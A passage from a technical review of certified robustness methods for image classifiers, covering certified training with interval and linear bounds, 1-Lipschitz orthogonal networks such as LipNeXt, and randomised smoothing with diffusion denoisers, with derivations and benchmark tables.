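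They blame two properties of the bounds, one of which is discontinuity. Consider a network that computes ReLU(x + w) + 1, where x and w both lie between −1 and 1. Its true minimum over x is 1 for every w, and interval bounds give this value exactly. CROWN bounds the ReLU from below with a line whose slope changes from 0 to 1 at w = 0, where U overtakes −L (L and U are the lower and upper bounds on the ReLU's input). CROWN's lower bound on the output is therefore 1 when w is just below zero, but almost 0 when w is just above. From w = 0.1, gradient ascent on this bound slowly increases w towards 1, although a small decrease to below zero would restore the bound to 1.

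The other property is sensitivity, which is how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. When the first layer's weights shift by δ, interval bounds are piecewise linear in δ. CROWN's upper line has slope U/(U − L), whose numerator and denominator both depend on δ, and later layers combine these ratios. With two ReLU layers and 100 units in every layer, the bound can be a ratio of polynomials of degree up to 60,000. Such functions can have many poor local optima.

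| Bounds in training | Tightness score | Certified | Discontinuous | Highly sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | 86.8% | no | no |
| Intervals for unstable ReLUs only (hBox) | 1.76 | 83.7% | yes | no |
| CROWN, with interval ranges for hidden units | 2.15 | 75.4% | yes | yes |
| Parallel lines around each ReLU (DeepZ) | 3.00 | 69.8% | no | yes |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | yes | yes |

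The pattern is consistent with the explanation but does not prove it. It covers only five relaxations, and DeepZ, which has one of the defects, did worse than two methods that have both. Jovanović and colleagues also tried to repair the relaxations, but none of the repaired versions did better than intervals. Removing CROWN's jumps, for example, made it looser.

Better evidence came from an experiment that changed the search and kept the bounds. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, averaged the loss over small random changes to the weights:

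L_σ(θ) = E[L(θ + δ)], with δ drawn from a normal distribution of standard deviation σ

Training can also average the loss over random noise added to the network's weights, whereas randomised smoothing adds noise to the input. The averaged loss is provably continuous and has derivatives of every order. The experiments averaged the gradient over only two noisy copies of the weights, which doubles the computation needed for training. On a CIFAR-10 network with 1.25 million parameters, at a perturbation radius of 2/255, CROWN-style bounds then gave a certified accuracy of 59.3%, compared with 56.4% for a leading interval-based method.

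So the search explains much of the paradox, at least for small radii. At 8/255, however, Balauca and colleagues certified 22.2% on a smaller network with smoothed tight bounds, compared with 25.7% with plain intervals and no smoothing. They used a version of smoothing that needs no gradients but takes more computation and searches less efficiently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the bounds. Linear bounds also still take too much computation to train the seven-layer network that most comparisons use.

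### Smaller boxes and mixed losses

The leading methods now keep the intervals but weaken their effect. SABR, from Müller and colleagues, runs an attack and then propagates a small box around the point the attack finds. The box has radius λε, with λ between 0 and 1, and SABR shifts its centre if needed to keep the box inside the original ball. At λ = 1 this is interval training, and as λ approaches 0 it becomes adversarial training. In the example above, with w = 1 and λ = ¼, the interval bound on the small box is 0.5. This is much closer to the true 0.7 than the bound of −0.1 for the whole ball, so there is less pressure to shrink w.

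MTL-IBP, which *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) introduced, simply adds the two losses:

loss = (1 − α) · (loss at the attacked image) + α · (interval loss)

With both methods, a low training loss does not prove that the network is robust, because a small box covers only part of the ball and a weighted average can fall below the true worst case. The final certificates are still sound, because a separate verifier checks the finished network over the whole ball.

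But that verifier needs more computation. For the original MTL-IBP network at 2/255, plain CROWN certified 51% of the test images, and a complete verifier certified 63%. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, spent 1,311 hours verifying a set of MTL-IBP networks at this radius with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Lowering the limit to 100 seconds cut this to 208 hours and left the trade-off between clean and certified accuracy unchanged.

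*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) introduces AD-CERT, which replaces the attack loss in this mixture. The method first trains a "teacher" network adversarially, then trains a "student" to give attacked images the same class probabilities that the teacher gives the clean ones. The interval loss keeps the student certifiable. The ordinary attack loss keeps falling as the margin between class scores grows, whereas the teacher's probabilities set a finite target for that margin. For example, if the teacher gives two classes probabilities of 80% and 10%, the student's scores for them should differ by ln 8, or about 2.1.

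Results are still sensitive to the weight α. Melis and colleagues varied it between 0.0005 and 0.05 on TinyImageNet, a set of 64-by-64-pixel photographs in 200 classes. Lowering α improved clean and empirical accuracy. Certified accuracy also improved at first, then fell sharply as α decreased further.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Mao and colleagues compared the older methods using one code base, one seven-layer architecture and systematic tuning. Melis and colleagues built AD-CERT on the same code and architecture but used a different verifier and different attacks. All figures are percentages of the test set.

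| Training | Clean, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Empirical, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 | Empirical, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (EDAC, an improved form) | 89.2 | ≈0 | 72.4 | 79.0 | ≈0 | 42.5 |
| Interval bounds | 67.5 | 56.0 | 56.1 | 48.5 | 35.3 | 35.5 |
| SABR | 77.9 | 63.6 | 65.6 | 52.7 | 35.3 | 36.1 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8 | 64.4 | 67.7 | 54.3 | 35.4 | 36.0 |
| AD-CERT | 79.2 | 65.1 | 68.4 | 53.7 | 35.8 | 36.7 |

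At 2/255 the newer methods clearly improve on plain intervals. At 8/255 all four certified methods are within about half a point of each other, and changing only the random seed can shift results by that much. Gowal and colleagues had reached 32.0% in 2018, so eight years of work on this approach have added less than four points. SortNet, a network without ReLUs whose design limits its Lipschitz constant to 1, does better at 8/255, with 40.4% certified and 54.8% clean accuracy.

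Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos give further reasons to distrust small differences. They tuned each method for many trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy instead of one, and several old methods improved sharply. At 2/255, CROWN-IBP, a 2020 method that combines interval and linear bounds, rose from 57.1% to 60.9% certified accuracy and from 67.6% to 76.3% clean accuracy. They also found that researchers commonly tune on the test images. When they tuned on separate images, the results were nearly always worse, so published figures, including most of their own, are somewhat too high.

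### Loose bounds or weaker networks?

The table gives a rough breakdown of the gap between certified training and adversarial training. At 2/255, the adversarially trained network correctly classifies 72.4% of images under attack, while AD-CERT certifies 65.1%, a difference of 7.3 points. AD-CERT's network correctly classifies 68.4% under attack, so at most 3.3 points come from the final verifier failing to prove robustness that exists. The other 4.0 points arise because AD-CERT's network is easier to attack. At 8/255, the difference is 6.6 points, and the verifier accounts for less than one.

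Better verifiers could thus add very little at 8/255. But loose bounds still do harm at this radius because they affect how the network is trained. Mao and colleagues compared the width of interval bounds with that of near-optimal bounds on trained networks. At small radii, the networks with the best certified accuracy had very loose interval bounds, so certifying them depended on a more precise verifier. Networks trained for large radii had much tighter interval bounds, which require severe restrictions on the weights. These restrictions reduce accuracy on unaltered images. At 8/255, AD-CERT's teacher classified 73.6% of these images correctly, while its student, with the same architecture, classified only 53.7%.

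The record for empirical robust accuracy at 8/255 is far higher, at about 74%. It comes from adversarial training with a far bigger network, many synthetic images and much more compute. The 38-point gap between this record and AD-CERT's 35.8% overstates the accuracy lost to certification, because about 31 of those points already separate the record from the adversarially trained seven-layer network. It is unknown whether certified training would gain as much from the same scale.

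Some images seem hard for every method. Mao and colleagues trained six networks on handwritten digits at ε = 0.3, each with a different certified training method. All six failed to certify the same 452 of 10,000 test images. If their failures had been independent, the expected number of shared failures would have been close to zero.

### Beyond small images

Progress on larger images has been slow. On TinyImageNet at a radius of only 1/255, AD-CERT certifies 28.2% of the test images. Kaulen and colleagues reached 30.7% certified accuracy and 39.8% clean accuracy just by tuning the older MTL-IBP. Ordinary training of the same architecture gives 48.0% clean accuracy.

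Gowal and colleagues trained a network on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, using images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. They certified 6.1% of the images against perturbations of up to 1/255, while a random guess would be right 0.1% of the time. CTBench and the two 2026 studies also use images no larger than 64 by 64, and their standard network has about 17 million parameters.

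## Limiting a network's sensitivity by design

Certified training still relies on a verifier to bound the finished network. A developer can avoid needing a verifier by building the network from layers that cannot magnify a change in their input by more than a known factor. Certifying an input then requires only one ordinary prediction. Researchers have applied this approach to full-sized ImageNet photographs, with networks of up to two billion parameters.

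### From sensitivity to a radius

In the ℓ2 norm, a network with Lipschitz constant L satisfies, for any two inputs x and x′,

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖₂ ≤ L‖x − x′‖₂

For class j to overtake the predicted class y, the difference f_y − f_j has to fall to zero. An attacker gets the most out of a given movement of the scores by lowering f_y and raising f_j equally. If each changes by c, the difference shrinks by 2c while the score vector moves by √2·c. An input change of size ε therefore reduces the difference by at most √2·L·ε, and the prediction is safe while this is less than the margin:

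certified radius = m(x) / (√2·L)

A two-class network may have just one score s(x), positive for one class and negative for the other. The radius is then |s(x)| / L, without the √2, because only one number can change.

The two-input network from the earlier sections has a single output, so the second formula applies. At (1, 0) the output is 1.5 and L is 2, which gives a radius of 0.75. The radius is exact because the output reaches zero at (0.25, 0).

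A large margin does not ensure robustness unless L is also small. Brau and colleagues compare two classifiers on the same CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary network has a margin of 10.2, but a perturbation of size about 0.07 can reduce it to zero. A network with L = 1 has a much smaller margin but a certified radius of 0.24.

### Why layers should preserve length

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a deep network is NP-hard, but multiplying the constants of its layers gives an upper bound. If one layer enlarges a change by at most a factor of K₁ and the next by at most K₂, the two together enlarge it by at most K₁K₂. The constant of a linear layer is the largest factor by which its matrix stretches any vector, and the constant of ReLU is 1.

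In the example, the first layer stretches every vector by √2 and the output weights (1, 1) have length √2, so the product is 2. Tripling the weights on x₂ gives a₁ = x₁ + 3x₂ and a₂ = x₁ − 3x₂. The first layer then stretches changes in x₂ by 3√2, which raises the product to 6. The certified radius drops to 0.25, although the true distance to the boundary is still 0.75.

Part of this error comes from multiplying the layers' constants, which assumes that the direction the first layer stretches most is also the direction to which the output is most sensitive. Here, a change in x₂ pushes a₁ and a₂ in opposite directions, and the output adds them. The network's true constant is √10, or about 3.16, which would give a radius of 0.47. The remaining error comes from using one constant for all inputs. The slope reaches 3.16 only where one ReLU is off, and it is 2 between (1, 0) and the boundary.

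An orthogonal matrix, one with WᵀW = I, preserves the length of every vector, so it has no most-stretched direction that could be misaligned with another layer's. The original first layer is √2 times an orthogonal matrix, which is why the product was exact. Most designers now aim for a Lipschitz constant of 1 in every layer, which makes the whole network "1-Lipschitz".

ReLU satisfies this limit, but it sets negative values to zero, which can leave a network less sensitive than the limit allows. For example, the function |x| has a Lipschitz constant of 1. A ReLU network can compute it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), but the product of its layer constants is √2 × √2 = 2, so holding that product to 1 would reduce the output to |x|/2. Lipschitz networks therefore usually replace ReLU with MaxMin, which takes values in pairs and outputs the larger followed by the smaller. MaxMin only reorders values,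 so it preserves the length of the vector, and it can express |x| with a product of exactly 1.

### Building orthogonal layers

The simplest way to limit a network's Lipschitz constant is to add a penalty to the training loss. The penalty (β/2)‖WᵀW − I‖², where β sets its strength, pushes each weight matrix W towards orthogonality but does not guarantee it. A related method, GloRo, estimates each layer's Lipschitz constant during training and includes the resulting certificate in the loss.

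Parameterisation gives a firmer guarantee. Training adjusts a free matrix θ, and a formula turns θ into a layer whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1 for any θ. In the table, A is θ − θᵀ, and D is the diagonal matrix whose diagonal entries are the row sums of the absolute values of θᵀθ.

| Method | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cayley transform | W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹ | orthogonal |
| Skew orthogonal convolution (SOC) | W = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + … | orthogonal if the series is complete |
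| Almost-orthogonal layer (AOL) | W = θD^(−1/2) | constant at most 1 |
| SDP-based Lipschitz layer (SLL) | x − 2θD⁻¹ReLU(θᵀx + b) | a nonlinear layer with constant at most 1 |
| Block reflector orthogonal layer (BRO) | W = I − 2θ(θᵀθ)⁻¹θᵀ | orthogonal and symmetric |

These formulas produce different sets of matrices. The example's first layer, divided by √2, is a reflection, so it reverses one direction and has an eigenvalue of −1. The Cayley transform cannot produce a matrix with that eigenvalue, as Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) note in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, and SOC produces only rotations. BRO produces this reflection from a θ with a single column, but it cannot produce most rotations in one layer.

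Convolutions are harder to make orthogonal, because an orthogonal kernel does not guarantee an orthogonal convolution. The usual remedy is to take a Fourier transform, which turns the convolution into an ordinary matrix across the channels at each frequency, and apply the formulas to those matrices. This takes a lot of memory on large images. *Orthogonium* (Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues, 2025) presents a library that builds kernels for orthogonal convolutions directly, and training with it on ImageNet takes at most 13% longer than with ordinary convolutions. While testing the library, Boissin and colleagues found that a published activation function had a Lipschitz constant of √2 instead of 1, so certificates that relied on it could be too large.

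The choice of layer has surprisingly little effect on the results. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, tested seven kinds of layer in the same architecture. On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, the field's standard test, certified accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 78.3%, with BRO highest and GloRo-style regularisation at 78.1%. Some of the spread reflects memory use, since the methods that needed the most memory could fit only two or six of these layers instead of twelve.

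Deeper networks are also harder to bound tightly. Most deep networks use residual blocks, which compute x + g(x), and the obvious bound on a block's constant is 1 plus the constant of g. That bound is tight only if x and g(x) change in the same direction, which rarely happens with thousands of dimensions, and the error multiplies from block to block. Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*, made g a single convolution with no activation, so the whole block is one linear map whose constant can be estimated directly.

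LiResNet was the first network to give deterministic certificates on ImageNet. It reached 45.6% clean accuracy and 35.0% certified accuracy at a perturbation radius of 36/255. Certifying all 50,000 validation images took less than a minute. On CIFAR-10, going from 6 to 18 blocks raised LiResNet's certified accuracy from 65.5% to 66.6%. A standard residual network stayed at about 60%, and a plain convolutional network failed to train at 18 blocks.

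### Losses that widen the margin

A 1-Lipschitz network's certificates can be correct but tiny, so training has to enlarge the margins between the correct class's score and the others. To certify a radius of 36/255, such a network needs a margin of √2 × 36/255, or about 0.2. With two classes, a margin of 0.2 gives the correct class a probability of only 55%. The ordinary cross-entropy loss for an image with this margin is still close to that of an undecided prediction, so training keeps widening the margin, even at the expense of harder images.

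A common loss therefore subtracts an offset from the correct class's score and divides all scores by a temperature t before computing the probabilities. At t = 1/32, the difference of 0.2 becomes 6.4 and the probability 99.8%, so training soon depends mostly on other images. Lowering the temperature favours clean accuracy over large radii. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) point out in *LiST* that dividing by t during training is equivalent to allowing a Lipschitz constant of 1/t. Rescaling the scores after training does not change the radius, because the margin and the Lipschitz constant change by the same factor.

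GloRo adds an artificial class whose score is the highest that any rival class could reach within ε, measured relative to the predicted class. An image is certified if the predicted class scores higher than the artificial one. But with many classes, the strongest rival keeps changing during training. Early in LiResNet's training on TinyImageNet, it changed between consecutive epochs for more than 30% of images. The EMMA loss raises all the rivals' scores at once, each by as much as an attack within its current certified radius could, up to ε. EMMA raised certified accuracy by 1.5 points on TinyImageNet but only 0.1 on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes.

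Lai and colleagues argue that a Lipschitz network cannot have large margins everywhere, so their "logit annealing" loss shrinks for images that already have a large margin. Their theoretical case is weak. It bounds a measure of capacity by L/τ times the average length of the input vectors, where τ is the target margin, but for CIFAR-10 images this bound is far above 1, and the measure can never exceed 1 anyway. The experiments are more persuasive. On ImageNet at 36/255, the new loss added 1.3 points of certified accuracy to LiResNet, a change in how the network shrinks its images added 0.5, and BRO layers added another 0.5. The combined network is called BRONet.

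### LipNeXt

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) controls the constant in a third way, by optimising directly on the set (or "manifold") of orthogonal matrices. The weights start out orthogonal, and every update keeps them orthogonal.

An ordinary gradient step would leave this set. LipNeXt converts the step into a skew-symmetric matrix A, one with Aᵀ = −A, and multiplies the current weights by its exponential:

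X ← X · exp(A), where exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …

The exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix A is a rotation, so multiplying an orthogonal weight matrix by it gives another orthogonal matrix. Computing the exponential in full at every training step would take too long, but large networks train with small steps, for which the first few terms of its power series are enough. LipNeXt stops at the A² term if the norm of A is below 0.05, at A³ if it is below 0.25, and at A⁴ if it is below 1. SOC uses the same series to build the weights themselves rather than small updates to them, so it needs more terms.

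Stopping early leaves a slight error. If R = I + A + A²/2, then RᵀR is I + A⁴/4 instead of I, which differs by less than two parts in a million when A has norm 0.05. These errors add up over many thousands of steps, so LipNeXt replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one once per epoch. It also adapts a stabilising method called Lookahead, which periodically moves the weights halfway back to an earlier position. The average of two orthogonal matrices is generally not orthogonal, so LipNeXt returns to the earlier matrix and applies half of the accumulated rotation. Without either correction, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 fell by just under one percentage point.

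The network also has to combine information from different pixels. Transformers do this with attention, which has no finite Lipschitz constant. An alternative that needs little computation is a depthwise convolution, which applies a separate small kernel to each channel. The LipNeXt paper states a theorem that such a convolution preserves length only if each kernel has a single non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. The convolution can then only shift each channel and, if the weight is −1, flip its sign.

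A convolution turns an image with one bright pixel into a copy of the kernel, placed at that pixel. Two such images with different bright pixels are at right angles, so a length-preserving convolution must keep their outputs at right angles too. If the kernel has several nonzero weights, some pair of these images produces copies that overlap only where the last weight of one meets the first weight of the other. The product of those two weights is not zero, so the outputs are not at right angles and the convolution does not preserve length.

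This argument requires an image at least twice as wide as the kernel. The published theorem omits that condition, and its proof has a gap. The proof derives that the weights sum to ±1 and their squares sum to 1, but the weights 2/3, 2/3 and −1/3 also satisfy both equations. This kernel preserves length on a row of three pixels that wraps around at the ends. The exception does not matter for small kernels on real images.

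LipNeXt uses shifts instead of convolutions. Each block rotates the channels with an orthogonal matrix, shifts a quarter of them by one pixel (a sixteenth in each of four directions) and rotates them back. A second orthogonal matrix mixes the channels again, and the activation takes the absolute value of three quarters of them. On CIFAR-10, at a perturbation radius of 36/255, this design certified 73.2% of the images, compared with 53.6% without shifts and 67.4% with all channels shifted. The LipNeXt paper suggests that shifting all the channels destroys information about where features were.

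### Generated training data

Much of the recent progress on small images comes from extra training images made by diffusion models trained only on the original training set. In *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, Hu, Leino and colleagues (2023) tested different mixtures of real and generated images on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255. Certified accuracy was 69.2% with real images alone, 75.4% with generated images alone, and 78.1% with three generated images for every real one.

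Generated images are thought to help because they are easier to classify. A Lipschitz network has difficulty fitting even its training set, and with easier images it uses less capacity on outliers. In support of this, adding eight large fully connected layers, which would normally risk overfitting, raised certified accuracy by 3.4 points.

*Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) suggests the opposite. Generated data raised certified accuracy by up to 5.28 points, and it helped most where the original network did much better on training images than on test images, which is a sign of overfitting. The two explanations may apply to networks of different sizes. Without generated data, enlarging LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters raised its certified accuracy at 36/255 from 71.2% to 73.2%, but lowered it at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%, a decline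 its designers attribute to overfitting.

With generated data, a 512-million-parameter LipNeXt reached 92.7% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, with 81.7% certified at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 and 55.8% at 108/255. These figures can't be compared directly with the much lower ones in the previous section because the perturbation regions differ. An ℓ2 ball needs a radius of about 111/255 to contain the ℓ∞ ball of radius 2/255, over which AD-CERT certified 65.1%. Certified training therefore remains ahead of this network for ℓ∞ perturbations.

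### How far size helps on ImageNet

The ImageNet results come from separate networks for the two radii, each tuned for its own.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean, 36/255 | Certified, 36/255 | Clean, radius 1 | Certified, radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | under 0.1 billion | no | 45.6% | 35.0% | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| BRONet | under 0.1 billion | no | 49.3% | 37.6% | – | – |
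| BRONet | under 0.1 billion | yes | 52.3% | 40.7% | – | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 55.9% | 40.3% | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 57.0% | 41.2% | 41.0% | 22.4% |

Training, at least, now scales well. An epoch of the billion-parameter LipNeXt takes 8.9 minutes on eight H100 GPUs, compared with 10.5 minutes for the much smaller BRONet. LipNeXt is faster partly because it can train in low-precision arithmetic, although rounding makes its Lipschitz constant only approximately 1.

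LipNeXt's gain in certified accuracy depends on the comparison. At radius 36/255, the largest LipNeXt leads BRONet by 3.6 points when both are trained on the same data, but by only 0.5 points when BRONet is trained with generated images, even though that BRONet has less than a twentieth as many parameters. LipNeXt might also improve with generated images on ImageNet, but there is no published result. At radius 1, LipNeXt leads LiResNet by 8.2 points and has more than twice its clean accuracy.

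In experiments on 400 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, widening the network kept raising certified accuracy, while the gains from added depth levelled off. At radius 1 and a fixed depth of 32 layers, going from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%, with each doubling of the parameters adding between 1.6 and 2.0 points. At a width of 2,048 channels, going from 8 to 32 layers raised certified accuracy from 22.4% to 26.2%, but 64 layers gave 26.9% and 128 gave 26.8%. With all 1,000 classes, doubling the parameters from one to two billion added 1.3 points.

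Certification improves with size, but accuracy is still low. ResNet-50, an ordinary network from 2015 with about 26 million parameters, classifies roughly 76% of ImageNet's validation images correctly. LipNeXt gets 57% with almost eighty times as many parameters, and 41% when trained for radius 1. The certified changes are also small. An ℓ2 change of 36/255, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 colour image, alters each value by less than a tenth of a brightness step, and a change of 1 alters it by about two thirds of a step.

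### Whether the lost accuracy is inevitable

In principle, a Lipschitz limit need not reduce accuracy. For any division of the inputs into two classes, the distance from an input to the boundary, counted as positive on one side and negative on the other, is a 1-Lipschitz function that reproduces the division and gives an exact certificate for every input. The limit restricts how steeply the score can change, but the boundary can still have any shape.

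Brau and colleagues review two theorems showing that real networks can also come close to this function. The first shows that networks with GroupSort, a generalisation of MaxMin that sorts larger groups, can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function as closely as desired, though the proof limits the weights in a way suited to the ℓ∞ norm. The second, from 2025, gives a similar result for 1-Lipschitz residual networks, even with ReLU. Both theorems concern networks with a single output, and nobody has proved the equivalent for the many outputs of an ImageNet classifier.

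These theorems do not establish how large the network must be or whether training will find the right weights. Hu, Zou and colleagues cite a result by Bubeck and Sellke that fitting data with a smooth function takes about d times as many parameters as fitting it with an unrestricted one, where d is the dimension of the data. For full-sized ImageNet photographs, d could be as high as 150,528, although real images vary in far fewer independent ways. By that estimate, even two billion parameters may be too few.

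## Certifying a noise-averaged version of the model

Certified training and Lipschitz layers restrict what a network can compute, which reduces its accuracy. Randomised smoothing leaves the network unrestricted and certifies its majority vote over many noisy copies of the input. Computing the certificate requires only the network's predictions.

### Voting without a proof

Researchers classified inputs by majority vote over noisy copies before they could certify the result. In *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification*, Cao and Gong (2017) used strong attacks to make a network misclassify an image of a handwritten zero as each of the other nine digits. They then sampled 10,000 points from a hypercube around each adversarial example, letting every pixel value move by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. For most of the examples, the network labelled the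 majority of these points as zeros. The attacks had moved the image just past the decision boundary, so most nearby points were still in the correct class.

Their defence, region-based classification, returns the label that the network predicts most often in a hypercube around the input. They made the hypercube as large as they could without losing accuracy on unaltered validation images. The strongest attacks succeeded every time against the plain network, but against region-based classification they succeeded less than 20% of the time on handwritten digits and less than 7% on CIFAR-10.

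These attacks, however, targeted the underlying network, because the vote has no gradient for an attacker to follow. When Cao and Gong doubled the perturbations to push the images further past the boundary, the success rate on digits rose to as much as 64%. The method gives no distance within which the vote is guaranteed not to change, so a better attack could do more damage.

### The worst possible base model

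Two groups later proved that a vote under random noise does come with such a distance. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, then found the largest distance that the vote alone can justify. Let F be the base model (the original network) and let z be Gaussian noise that changes every pixel value independently with standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier is

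g(x) = argmax_c P(F(x + z) = c), with z drawn from N(0, σ²I)

Suppose the base model returns "stop sign" for noisy copies of x with probability at least p, where p is more than ½. An attacker who changes the input by δ shifts every noisy copy by δ, which makes some of the base model's errors more likely. The proof uses no fact about the base model except p, so it has to cover the worst base model consistent with p.

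To find that model, compare how likely a point x′ is after the shift with how likely it was before. The ratio of the two densities is

exp((δ·(x′ − x) − ‖δ‖²/2) / σ²)

It grows in the direction of δ and is constant on any flat surface perpendicular to δ. The worst base model returns "stop sign" on a region that had probability p before the shift and has as little as possible afterwards. The way to build this region is to fill it with the points that have the lowest ratios until their original probability reaches p. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests, proves that no other choice does worse. The region is therefore a half-space:

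δ·(x′ − x) ≤ σ‖δ‖Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. The half-space ends Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations from x, and the attacker's change moves the centre of the cloud ‖δ‖/σ standard deviations towards that edge. The probability of "stop sign" after the shift is then Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above ½ as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). So

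certified radius = σΦ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the radius is 1.16. The radius falls to 0.64 at p = 0.9 and to 0.13 at p = 0.6.

The last figure is low partly because the formula assumes that a single rival class gets all the remaining votes. If the strongest rival gets at most p₂, the radius is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)). If the top class gets 60% of the votes and its strongest rival gets 10%, the radius would be 0.38. Most implementations use the simpler formula because it needs only one estimate.

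The formula cannot be improved without more information about F, because for any change longer than the radius, the half-space model matches the observed probabilities and its vote changes. If the base model is linear, smoothing does not change its predictions, and the certified radius equals the exact distance to the decision boundary.

The certificate covers the noise-averaged classifier, not the base network, as the two-input example from the earlier sections illustrates. At (1, 0), with σ = 0.5, the margin is positive for about 95.9% of noisy inputs, which gives a certified radius of 0.87. The base network's boundary is only 0.75 away, at (0.25, 0), so its answer changes inside the certified ball. The noise-averaged classifier keeps the same answer at (0.25, 0) because about 63% of the noisy copies of that point still have a positive margin.

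Cohen and colleagues also note a connection to Lipschitz networks. For any base model, Φ⁻¹(p) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance the input moves. The smoothed model's score, Φ⁻¹(p), therefore has a known Lipschitz constant, and dividing the score by that constant gives the same radius, σΦ⁻¹(p).

### Estimating the vote

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

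1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the input and note the most frequent class.
2. Classify 100,000 fresh copies and count how many receive that class.
3. From the count, compute a lower bound on p that has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high.
4. If the bound is above ½, certify the class with radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

The second step needs fresh copies because the class that leads in the first sample may lead partly by chance. The allowance for sampling error is usually small. For example, if 99,000 of the 100,000 copies agree, the lower bound is 98.9%, and at σ = 0.5 the radius is just under 1.15 instead of 1.16.

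The allowance matters much more when the base model is nearly always right. Even if all n copies agree, the lower bound is only α^(1/n), where α is the error level. For α = 0.001 and n = 100,000, the bound is 0.99993 and the certified radius is 3.8σ, or 1.9 at σ = 0.5. Even a base model that returns the same class for every input, whose true radius is infinite, can't be certified beyond this limit. With 10,000 copies the limit is 1.6, and doubling it from 1.9 to 3.8 would take more than 500 trillion copies. In practice, the only way to certify larger radii is to add more noise, which makes the images harder to classify.

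Ordinary predictions need far fewer noisy copies of the input than certificates do. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues made each prediction from 100 copies in 0.15 seconds, whereas a certificate took 110 seconds. The prediction procedure abstains unless one class has a statistically clear lead. It abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000.

An attacker can make the program abstain much of the time with a change inside the certified radius. Such a change can bring the vote close to a tie, although it cannot alter the class that an exact vote would return. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the leading class keeps a comfortable majority.

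### Any network, many times over

The proof places no condition on the base model, which can have any size and any kind of layer. Computing the certificate doesn't require access to the model's weights. The computation needed is the number of samples times that of one prediction, so it grows more slowly with the width of the network than the computation for linear bounds. Later methods randomise quantities other than pixel values, such as the angle of a rotation, or replace the vote with another statistic, such as the median of a detector's box coordinates.

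This generality requires many samples. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that each certificate takes tens or hundreds of thousands, and that few researchers have tried to reduce the number. One method that does this searches for a smaller sample size that lowers the certified radius by no more than a set amount.

The base model also has to classify very noisy images. A full-sized ImageNet photograph has 150,528 values, so noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical ℓ2 length of about 194, while the certified radius is about 1. Ordinary networks are not trained on such images and classify them badly, so Cohen and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on images with the same noise. They certified 49% of ImageNet test images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 and 37% at a radius of 1. A perturbation of length 1 can change 1,000 pixel values by 8 brightness steps each, or 100 values by 25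 steps each.

More noise allows larger certified radii but lowers accuracy on unaltered images. The model behind the 49% figure used σ = 0.25 and classified 67% of unaltered images correctly. At radius 3, σ = 1 gave the highest certified accuracy, 12%, but accuracy on unaltered images fell to 44%. Later training methods optimized the smoothed classifier directly, for example by attacking it during training, and raised the best certified accuracy at radius 0.5 to 57%.

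### Removing the noise first

Training a separate network for each noise level makes no use of the accurate classifiers that already exist. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) instead put a custom-trained denoiser in front of an ordinary pretrained classifier. The certificate remains valid because the denoiser and classifier together count as the base model. But the denoised images were of poor quality, and the method certified only 33% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5.

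Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the custom denoiser with a diffusion model, a kind of image generator that learns to remove noise of every strength. It trains on images of the form

√αₜ · x + √(1 − αₜ) · noise

where αₜ falls as the step number t rises. Smoothing adds noise without shrinking the image, so the two have to be matched. The method picks the step at which (1 − αₜ)/αₜ = σ², with σ measured on the diffusion model's own pixel scale, and multiplies the noisy image by √αₜ. The diffusion model then estimates the clean image, and the classifier labels the estimate. Neither model needs any further training.

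A 552-million-parameter diffusion model combined with a 305-million-parameter classifier certified 71.1% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5, 14 percentage points more than any earlier method, and 54.3% at radius 1.

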